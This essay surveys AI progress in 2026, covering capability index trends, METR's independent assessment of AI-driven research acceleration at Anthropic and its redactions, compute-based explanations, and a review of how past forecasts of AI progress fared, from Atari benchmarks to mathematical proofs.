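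The next few months provide better evidence about the industry. On the scores that Epoch AI used in September, GPT-5.5 Pro was slightly ahead of the reasoning trend in April, and Claude Fable 5 was half a point ahead when Anthropic released it in June. No model released by mid-August beat Fable 5's 162.5. By then the trend had reached 164.5, so the best available model was about seven weeks behind it. A lasting change to three or four times the old pace across the industry would have added about 7 to 10 points in those two months.

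This doesn't show what was happening inside Anthropic, because a developer can have a much stronger model than any it has released, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But up to August, public models gave no sign that the jump had begun a faster trend. Their scores fit a company catching up, or a one-time gain from a larger model, at least as well as they fit a faster trend.

### Where models stood in late 2026

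OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a new ECI record of 166. The reasoning trend predicted 165.3, so GPT-6 Astra was less than three weeks ahead of the trend. Epoch AI also calculates separate scores from mathematics and software engineering tests, and GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. The 6-point difference equals about five months of progress on the overall trend. Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher in software engineering, with 167.

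The index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own set of tests, gave a different ranking. It found that GPT-6 Astra only matched the best existing overall score, held by Fable 5.1, but did so at about 40% of the cost per task.

By October, GPT-6 Astra's score had changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it at 169, level with Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166. Epoch AI calculates all the scores together, so new models and test results can change older models' scores. Taken at face value, the October score put GPT-6 Astra about three months ahead of the September trend instead of under three weeks.

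The same problem affects the newest models. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the index in late 2026, and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* page listed 173 as the highest score of any model in December. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates Fable 5.2's release to 9 November. Extending the September trend to that date gives 167.9, which is 5.1 points lower, or just over four months of progress at 14 points a year.

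| Model | Score | September trend at release | Months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, as scored in September | 166 | 165.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra, as scored in October | 169 | 165.3 | 3.1 |
| Highest score in December, dated to 9 November | 173 | 167.9 | 4.3 |

Some of that lead comes from the change in scores. Opus 4.5 rose from 150 points in September to 152 in December, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 153. GPT-6 Astra's score had already risen three points between September and October. If changes of two or three points also raised the top score in December, the leading models were only about two or three months early. The estimate assumes a release on 9 November, and a later release would shorten a model's lead by the length of the delay. Refitting the trend to the December scores would measure the lead most reliably.

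Even the full 5.1 points would not clearly show a new trend. Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for 9 November extends to 173.9, so a score of 173 is high but still within the range expected for the next record. The interval also covers only the scatter and uncertainty in the September data, not the later changes to the index. If the lead keeps growing over several more releases on a consistently calculated index, a change in slope will become much more likely.

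A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee equal progress in ordinary work. In the October tests described by Mantell and Stewart, six models attempted 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work. They did best on well-defined tasks such as programming and data analysis, and worst on designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two new leaders still did not meet the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

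## An outside investigation of faster progress at Anthropic

Outsiders who study Anthropic's public scores do not know what the company spends on experiments or how good its unreleased models are. In August 2026 Anthropic began giving METR access to some of this information. METR published the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November.

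METR staff spent just over eleven weeks on the investigation, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's records and on what Anthropic's staff said.

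### How much faster

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade. METR was very uncertain about it and would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3x or 3x.

The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. METR could put released and unreleased models on one timeline by using the date when each became available to most employees. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

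As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed and got estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. An index has to place easy and hard tasks on a single scale, and if an analyst spaces the hardest tasks further apart, the newest models will seem to be improving faster because they differ mainly on those tasks. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone cannot rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

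The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models, in which case 1.9 could better reflect Anthropic's own pace.

METR's 1.9 is close to the ratio of 1.86 that Anthropic calculated in April, assuming the pace changed at Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview was then the only model well above the old trend line, so a single jump would have fitted the data as well as a faster pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the newer internal models rule out a single jump because they continue to climb faster than the old trend.

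A jump and a smaller change of slope could still have happened together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that a slope 1.63 times the earlier one then matched the data quite well. The ratio was 1.69 when dprkay allowed researchers ten weeks after an early version of Mythos to start benefiting from it.

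Both descriptions can fit the same rise over a year. On dprkay's reading of the graph, METR's faster line rises by about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 15.3. If the old pace had continued for six months after October 2025, it would have added 7.6 points. If Mythos had then brought a jump of 9 points, and the next six months had run at 1.63 times the old pace, adding 12.5, the total would again be about 29 points. But the pace at the end of the year would be 25 points a year instead of 29, and the jump may have come from the size of one model.

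Different families of models also give different slopes. dprkay found that scores for the Opus models had recently risen by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller Opus models would overtake the larger Mythos models. The Opus models may have risen faster because Anthropic was training them on Mythos's output, which would let them improve quickly until they had nearly caught up. dprkay guessed that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one, but warned that the pattern could be noise.

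### The causes, and the evidence Anthropic redacted

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, although training compute was still growing and still making the models better. This weakens the simplest alternative explanation to better methods, that Anthropic had begun to increase the size of its training runs more quickly.

It does not necessarily explain the jump at Mythos. As dprkay points out, Mythos could have been on the long-run trend for training compute while Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, was well below it. Compute would then explain much of the difference between the two models, even though the overall trend had not changed.

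METR guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It was very uncertain about this, and thought other factors had probably played a large role when the speed-up began in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people do research. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described early signs of such contributions.

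The interviews show how such help might speed up research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried many more. But the staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quoted mentioned hiring, and one called it the biggest factor. Another researcher favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

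Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it had removed confidential details that might help its competitors speed up. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

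Readers can partly check the estimate of 1.9, since dprkay was able to fit other lines to METR's graph, but they cannot check the figure of 80% this way. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz says Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to verify but defended them as commercially necessary. METR wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

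Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter. METR said much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. The 80% figure is best read as the opinion of well-informed people who had seen evidence their critics had not.

### R&D compute as another explanation

With training compute ruled out, the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments remains a possible explanation. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive search. Before it, companies run experiments at various sizes, generate artificial data and train models that they never release. A company's R&D compute could therefore start growing much faster while the compute for its final training runs kept growing at the same rate.

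Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this probably happened. If AI helps researchers produce more ideas and write experiments faster, they need more chips to run those experiments, so a company has a strong reason to increase both together. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress per year ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

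Labour here means the research work done by people and AI together. Doubling only labour multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or 1.46. Doubling only R&D compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. Doubling both multiplies it by 2, because the exponents add up to 1.

The formula also implies how much compute a company should buy. The benefit of one more unit of compute depends on the ratio of labour to compute. When AI doubles labour, that ratio doubles and extra compute becomes more valuable. If the price of compute and the value of progress stay the same, the company should buy compute until the ratio returns to its old level, which means doubling its compute too.

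The table shows several ways to double the pace of software progress under this formula. Both inputs are relative to what Anthropic would have had if the inputs had kept growing at their old rates. The last column shows AI's share on a logarithmic scale.

| What changes | Labour | R&D compute | Share due to AI's effect on labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistance only | 3.5× | 1× | 100% |
| AI assistance, with a small increase in compute | 2.7× | 1.4× | 80% |
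| AI assistance, with compute in proportion | 2× | 2× | 55% |
| Compute only | 1× | 4.7× | 0% |

Tadepalli considers the case with compute in proportion the most likely. METR attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI, but in this case only 55% of that is due to AI, so AI's share falls below half, to 44%. R&D compute accounts for 36%, and the remaining 20% is still due to whatever other factors METR had in mind.

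The weakest assumption is that the price of compute stays the same. Anthropic can get more R&D compute only by buying chips or by diverting them from training and paying customers, and both may become more expensive as it needs more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's answer that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an extra unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute. This agrees with the formula, under which a company that doubled its labour would then increase its R&D compute by only about 23%.

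Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips from other uses. For AI's share to reach 80%, the company would have to have made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a leading laboratory. Barlark mentions that METR's figure could also hold if labour had an exponent of about 0.9. But Epoch AI estimates that companies spend less on research staff than on R&D compute. If they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labour's exponent should be lower than 0.55.

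All this is an argument about what a sensible company would do, and nobody outside Anthropic knows whether its R&D compute grew faster after October 2025. Barlark quotes one of the interviewed researchers as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", which suggests that a shortage of chips was holding up experiments. But METR saw no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep adding compute.

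Tadepalli's conclusion also affects the argument in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), which assumes that labour grew faster and compute did not. Since progress still doubled, Davidson rejects the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel most of the benefit from faster researchers. If Anthropic doubled its R&D compute at the same time, the past year is much weaker evidence against that view, because nobody has seen what AI assistance achieves without extra compute.

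METR and Tadepalli may partly be answering different questions. Anthropic might never have wanted the extra R&D compute without AI assistance. If so, removing the AI would also remove the gain from the compute, and it is reasonable to credit AI with both gains, as Tadepalli suggests METR may have done. The shares credited to AI and to compute depend on what an analyst imagines removing, as they do for the transformer and the compute that companies bought for it.

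The difference matters if a government limits R&D compute. In the case where both inputs double, holding compute to its old growth would cut the pace from 2 times the earlier pace to 1.46 times. Tadepalli therefore thinks the argument supports such limits. If AI assistance had doubled the pace without any extra compute, holding compute to its old growth would not have changed the speed-up so far.

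A company could settle much of this by publishing how its use of compute changes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how the company allocates compute and gives a snapshot of its figures. A series of these snapshots could show whether R&D compute has started growing faster, which a single one cannot.

### A late arrival of the 2024 break

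In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that includes comments on METR's assessment, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. On the public ECI, the industry's pace roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the first reasoning models appeared. When nostalgebraist separated the scores by company, this speedup appeared in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and the public scores are enough to show it.

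Each company therefore seems to have sped up once, by a similar amount, about a year apart. Nobody attributes OpenAI's earlier speedup to AI assistance, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. The usual explanation is large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and nostalgebraist asks why that should not also explain Anthropic's later speedup. Anthropic's old pace had been slightly faster than OpenAI's, so doubling it was enough for Anthropic to catch up and take the lead.

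Some of the evidence fits this well. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were both below the industry's reasoning trend when they came out, as they would be if Anthropic had been late to benefit from the new methods. If part of the speed-up was Anthropic catching up, that would also help explain why METR's estimate is lower, at 1.4, when it includes all developers. OpenAI's researchers use AI heavily too. dprkay estimated from one of OpenAI's graphs that its heaviest users each used about $7,500 of AI a day in August 2026. If AI use doubled the pace at Anthropic, one might expect OpenAI to have sped up a second time, but nostalgebraist does not find the industry moving at four times its original pace.

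The timing is a problem for this explanation, because Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, well before its pace changed. The explanation works only if the company did not use reinforcement learning on a large enough scale until many months later. That is possible, but the public scores do not show it. They are also too sparse and noisy to establish that the two breaks were the same size.

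METR's account is compatible with part of this explanation, because METR also attributes a large role in late 2025 to factors other than AI. The disagreement is mainly about why the faster pace has lasted. METR believes that AI assistance gradually became the main cause, but its reasons are among the redacted evidence. OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, at first without much help from AI, so a lasting speed-up is not by itself a sign of AI assistance. A further rise in Anthropic's pace would support METR's account, but a steady pace would fit either one.

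### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI assistance did double the pace of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, estimates how much faster.

Effective compute grows through both larger training runs and better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of growth a year on a logarithmic scale, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three, so they are improving three times as fast as before. If algorithms had originally contributed twice as much as training compute, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's range is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain.

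Researchers also need compute to test new algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so each has an exponent of 0.5. If compute for experiments grows no faster than before, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast then requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

That is what the speed-up requires at the start. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so each further improvement takes more work, while Anthropic hires people at roughly the old rate. AI therefore has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, labour would need to have increased perhaps 10-fold, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

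In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the post in which Greenblatt set out his formula, a fourfold gain means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI tools or to give them up and have every technical employee do four hours' work in each hour. The speedup would have to apply to meetings and thinking as well as to programming. A 10-fold increase is therefore not the same as having ten times as many employees, who would get in one another's way.

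Cotra points out that staff reported a similar figure. In informal emoji polls that October, employees estimated how much Anthropic's best internal model sped up their own work, and the average answer was about 12-fold. METR considered this very loose evidence, and programmers tend to overestimate such gains, so the polls don't strongly support Cotra's calculation.

Firmer evidence supports a smaller gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several economic models to that figure, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had at least doubled researchers' output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the modelling.

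Tadepalli's argument would lower Cotra's estimate considerably. If Anthropic increased its R&D compute in proportion to labour, it would have needed only 2 to 3 times as much of each at the start, instead of 4 to 9 times as much labour. Kwa's result is compatible with either range. METR's findings could therefore imply researchers working 10 times as fast, or much closer to 3 times, depending largely on how much R&D compute Anthropic added.

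### Anthropic's policy threshold

Anthropic has its own reason to work out the cause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safety measures to its models' abilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. According to Cotra, the version in force since July 2026 sets two conditions for reaching it. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

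In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR used one of the leading indicators in the private version to calculate that progress had sped up 1.97 times. Readers of the public version could easily have assumed a much smaller number.

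METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the main assessment, agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, in the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic already had.

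The first condition depends on the choice of baseline. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy defines the baseline as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If nostalgebraist is right that reinforcement learning produced the faster pace of late 2025, that pace may belong in the baseline. Anthropic would then have to double that pace again to meet the condition.

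The second condition is hard to apply because it is unclear how to classify R&D compute. If Tadepalli is right, AI assistance gave Anthropic a reason to buy more of it, and the two together doubled the pace. The speed-up could be attributed to AI, which started the process, or partly to compute, which the policy treats as a separate cause. The word "plausibly" sets a low standard of proof, so METR's 80% would probably meet it despite the uncertainty. If the share were 44%, the answer would depend on whether Anthropic counts the extra R&D compute as a consequence of AI or as another input.

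## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Brundage argued in 2016 that AI breakthroughs surprise people partly because almost nobody makes regular forecasts. The predictions about Go by Coulom and Yamashita were isolated remarks. Since then, organisers of contests, surveys and forecasting panels have collected numerical predictions about AI years in advance. Many of the outcomes are now known, and the forecasts have often been badly wrong, so a lack of forecasts cannot fully explain the surprise.

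### Two sources of error

A forecaster can misjudge how much compute, data and effort developers will use, or what result those inputs will produce. Suppose again that a score rises by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and by 5 points a year from better algorithms. The score is now 50, and a forecaster expects compute to grow tenfold over two years, so the forecast is 50 + 10 + 10 = 70.

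Developers instead increase compute a hundredfold, and the score reaches 86. If the forecaster had known about the extra compute, the same rule would have given 50 + 20 + 10 = 80. So 10 of the 16 missing points came from misjudging the inputs, and 6 from misjudging what they would yield. In general:

total error = (forecast with actual inputs − original forecast) + (actual result − forecast with actual inputs)

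The two errors can also offset each other. If the score had reached only 72, the forecast would have looked excellent, just 2 points too low, even though the forecaster had failed to anticipate 10 points' worth of compute and had overestimated the effect of compute by 8 points.

The calculation requires a rule that links inputs to results. Most forecasters give only a number and a date, so the split usually has to be a rough judgement.

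### Brundage's forecasts for 2017

In January 2017, Brundage published forecasts for several areas of AI and gave each forecast a probability. A year later, he scored them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018).

The most precise forecasts concerned Atari video games. Researchers trained the same learning program separately on each of about 50 games and compared its scores with those of a professional games tester, whose level counted as 100%. The best median score in 2016 was about 150%, or 250% if researchers tuned the program for each game. Brundage extended the past scores on a graph and gave an 80% chance that the best median would be between 300% and 500% by the end of 2017. A system called Ape-X then reached 434%.

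However, Ape-X used far more compute and game experience than earlier systems. The best comparable result that Brundage knew of with 2016-level resources was 223%, by a system called Rainbow. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped him judge the results, said that comparing such different systems was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in the technology. The raw trend had continued only because Ape-X used more resources. If Brundage had forecast the score for a fixed amount of compute, he would have been wrong.

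That distinction changes Brundage's overall result. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. He reported 0.22, slightly better than chance, but his sum included one forecast he had meant to leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21. Bellemare thought three of the successful Atari forecasts would have failed at equal compute. Counting those as failures raises the score to 0.30, worse than chance.

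One forecast by Brundage did specify an input. He gave a 70% chance that a program would match the score of A3C, a leading 2016 system, with 5% as much data. He and Bellemare decided that Rainbow had done so. Such forecasts are hard to score if researchers do not report the inputs, and the two struggled to find out how much data A3C had used. Bellemare first assumed 320 million frames of play, which would have made Rainbow just miss the target, and then worked out from other papers that the figure was probably about a billion.

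All of Brundage's errors were overestimates of progress. He had given a 70% chance to superhuman play at Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires long exploration before any reward, and a 60% chance to human-level speech recognition on most benchmarks. He thought he had relied too heavily on a few optimistic experts. He may also have misjudged how much speech training data would grow. Training sets had hardly grown beyond about 20,000 hours of recordings, and he thought a bigger push to collect data might have been enough to reach human level. His forecasts based on quantitative trends did better than those based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a field was.

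### The MATH contest and Minerva

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sponsored a contest in which experienced forecasters predicted scores on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters' median prediction for the end of June 2022 was 12.7%, and they did not expect a score of about 50% until 2025. At the end of that month, Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3%.

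The forecasters also underestimated performance on a broad test of academic knowledge, by about 10 points. They were nearly right about a video-recognition test, and too optimistic about how well image classifiers would resist deliberate attempts to fool them. They underestimated language models, especially in mathematics, but not AI in general.

Google built Minerva in three sizes by further training PaLM, a family of general language models, on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It then had each model write many solutions to every problem and took the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. Google's published scores show roughly how much each step contributed.

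| Model size (parameters) | PaLM | With mathematical training | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM model had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, OpenAI's best-known model at the time of the contest. Without mathematical training or voting, it still scored only 8.8%, less than the forecasters expected. The training added 24.8 points and voting another 16.7. The smallest Minerva model had less than a twentieth as many parameters as GPT-3 but scored twice the forecast.

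Model size mattered much more once the other two steps were in place. Moving from the smallest model to the largest raised PaLM's score by 7.3 points, and raised Minerva's score with voting by 24.9 points. So a larger model alone cannot explain why the forecast missed, but no smaller version of Minerva reached 50%.

In one sense the forecasters misjudged the inputs, since mathematical text counts as data and generating many solutions per problem takes compute. But Google could already have collected the text and sampled many answers in 2021. The forecasters lacked a reason to think that these steps, which needed fairly few resources, would help so much. Knowing Minerva's inputs in advance would probably not have brought their forecasts close to 50%.

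An earlier estimate based on inputs was much further off. In 2021, Dan Hendrycks, Steinhardt and the other creators of MATH calculated that if scores kept rising with model size at the same rate, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%. Minerva passed 40% with 62 billion parameters, or about 6 × 10^10. The calculation varied model size but held the training data and sampling method fixed, and both of those changed with Minerva. The researchers had warned that simply making models larger would be impractical and that better methods would probably be necessary.

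### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran a larger exercise from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who analysed some of the results with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of predicting events) and 89 experts in subjects related to existential risk.

In one question, superforecasters and AI experts predicted when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median date was 2035, and they gave a 2.3% chance that it would happen by 2025. The experts' median date was 2030, and they gave an 8.6% chance. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems with gold-medal scores.

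The participants knew about Minerva, whose result came out in the first month of the tournament, so they had just seen how quickly AI's mathematical ability could improve. The reasoning models that later helped AI reach this level did not yet exist. Neither company has published enough about its compute to show how much an accurate forecast of spending would have helped.

The tournament also asked participants to forecast an input, the amount spent on compute for the largest AI experiment. The superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 was about $35 million. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the forecasts closed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that it had cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's much lower estimate of about $40 million includes only the energy and the share of the chips' value used up in training. Even by that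 measure, OpenAI had already spent more than the superforecasters predicted for the end of 2024. They had misjudged current spending as well as future spending, but OpenAI did not announce GPT-4 until March 2023.

In 2020, Cotra published a model of when developers could afford enough compute to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. With her own assumptions, the model gave about a 46% chance that they could do so by 2050. With the superforecasters' assumptions about hardware prices, spending and efficiency, it gave a 35% chance by 2070. Hadshar found it striking that some of the participants' forecasts about compute were already wrong in 2023, even though they had made them later than Cotra made hers, and for an earlier date.

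Both calculations used the same rule for what compute would achieve, so the whole gap comes from the superforecasters' more cautious expectations about inputs and efficiency. When asked directly, the superforecasters predicted even later dates, so they also expected the same inputs to achieve less than the model implied.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

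Many of the forecasts came from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that Todd had joined in August 2025. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are hard tests of mathematics and programming, respectively.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
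| METR time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Models had beaten Todd's forecasts for the two tests by the end of 2025, a year early. Most people had forecast much lower scores, so their forecasts were off by even more. Todd had not expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030.

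Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

The second reason cannot explain the whole miss on FrontierMath, because models also improved much faster on the test than Todd expected. The ratio of right answers to wrong ones is a fairer measure of progress on such a test than the percentage, since it keeps rising even when the percentage is close to 100. Todd's forecasts of 32% in 2026 and 97% in 2030 imply that this ratio would grow nearly threefold a year. Between the end of 2025 and September 2026 it grew about 23-fold, which would have taken three years at Todd's rate.

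Some forecasts held up better. Todd's range for the time horizon still looked right in October, and most forecasters had correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP. Todd estimates that events had moved at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It projected $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

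The list is weaker evidence of bad forecasting than its length suggests, because the errors are not independent. If AI improves unusually fast for a year and a half, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low. The errors in Brundage's 2017 list were overestimates, and forecasters who had lowered their estimates to correct for them would have done even worse in 2026.

The scoring also doesn't separate the two sources of error. Higher revenue paid for more compute than forecasters probably expected, so some of their errors on benchmarks may have come from underestimating compute. The size of that effect is unknown because none of the listed forecasters stated how much compute they assumed.

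### Mathematics in autumn 2026

AI's results in mathematics in autumn 2026 surprised many of the people who knew most about the field. It should have been one of the easiest to forecast, because it had regular benchmarks and plenty of published predictions.

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey that asked when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd, who himself estimated a 7% chance that it would happen by the end of 2027. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved a Millennium Prize problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down.

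Eleven days earlier, in *AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, Schneier and Rafi (2026) had called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". They were arguing against a gloomier view that was already common. About 40 leading mathematicians had met at OpenAI's offices that month to discuss the future of their profession, so some evidently expected large changes.

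In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Claude had, however, raised the proportion of the relevant points known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic wrote in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that it did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude.

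Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, had been following the Riemann hypothesis for years. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that they expected a solution in the 2040s as late as July, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. Many of them do not update old forecasts, so they probably really expected it somewhat earlier, but not close to 2026. Claude did no better, giving a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day period when somebody asked.

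### What the proofs cost

OpenAI has disclosed some of the resources it used on the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on it, running on a model that was not publicly available. *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (Hutchison, 2026) reports that they took about 88 hours. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) estimates that the work required 6.5 × 10^23 operations and cost about $2.7 million, or roughly $3 per agent-hour.

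The 88 hours do not include earlier human work on the problem. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge used Anthropic's models for about a year to work on an approach that two other mathematicians had developed. On 15 August, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that a simpler version of the equations, for fluids without friction, can break down. This was a key step towards solving the full problem, and OpenAI announced its proof 24 days later.

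Most of the results that OpenAI published on 6 October were far cheaper. They covered 372 open problems, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average compute at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, convert the three hours very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. Binder's average for nine solved problems is $110.

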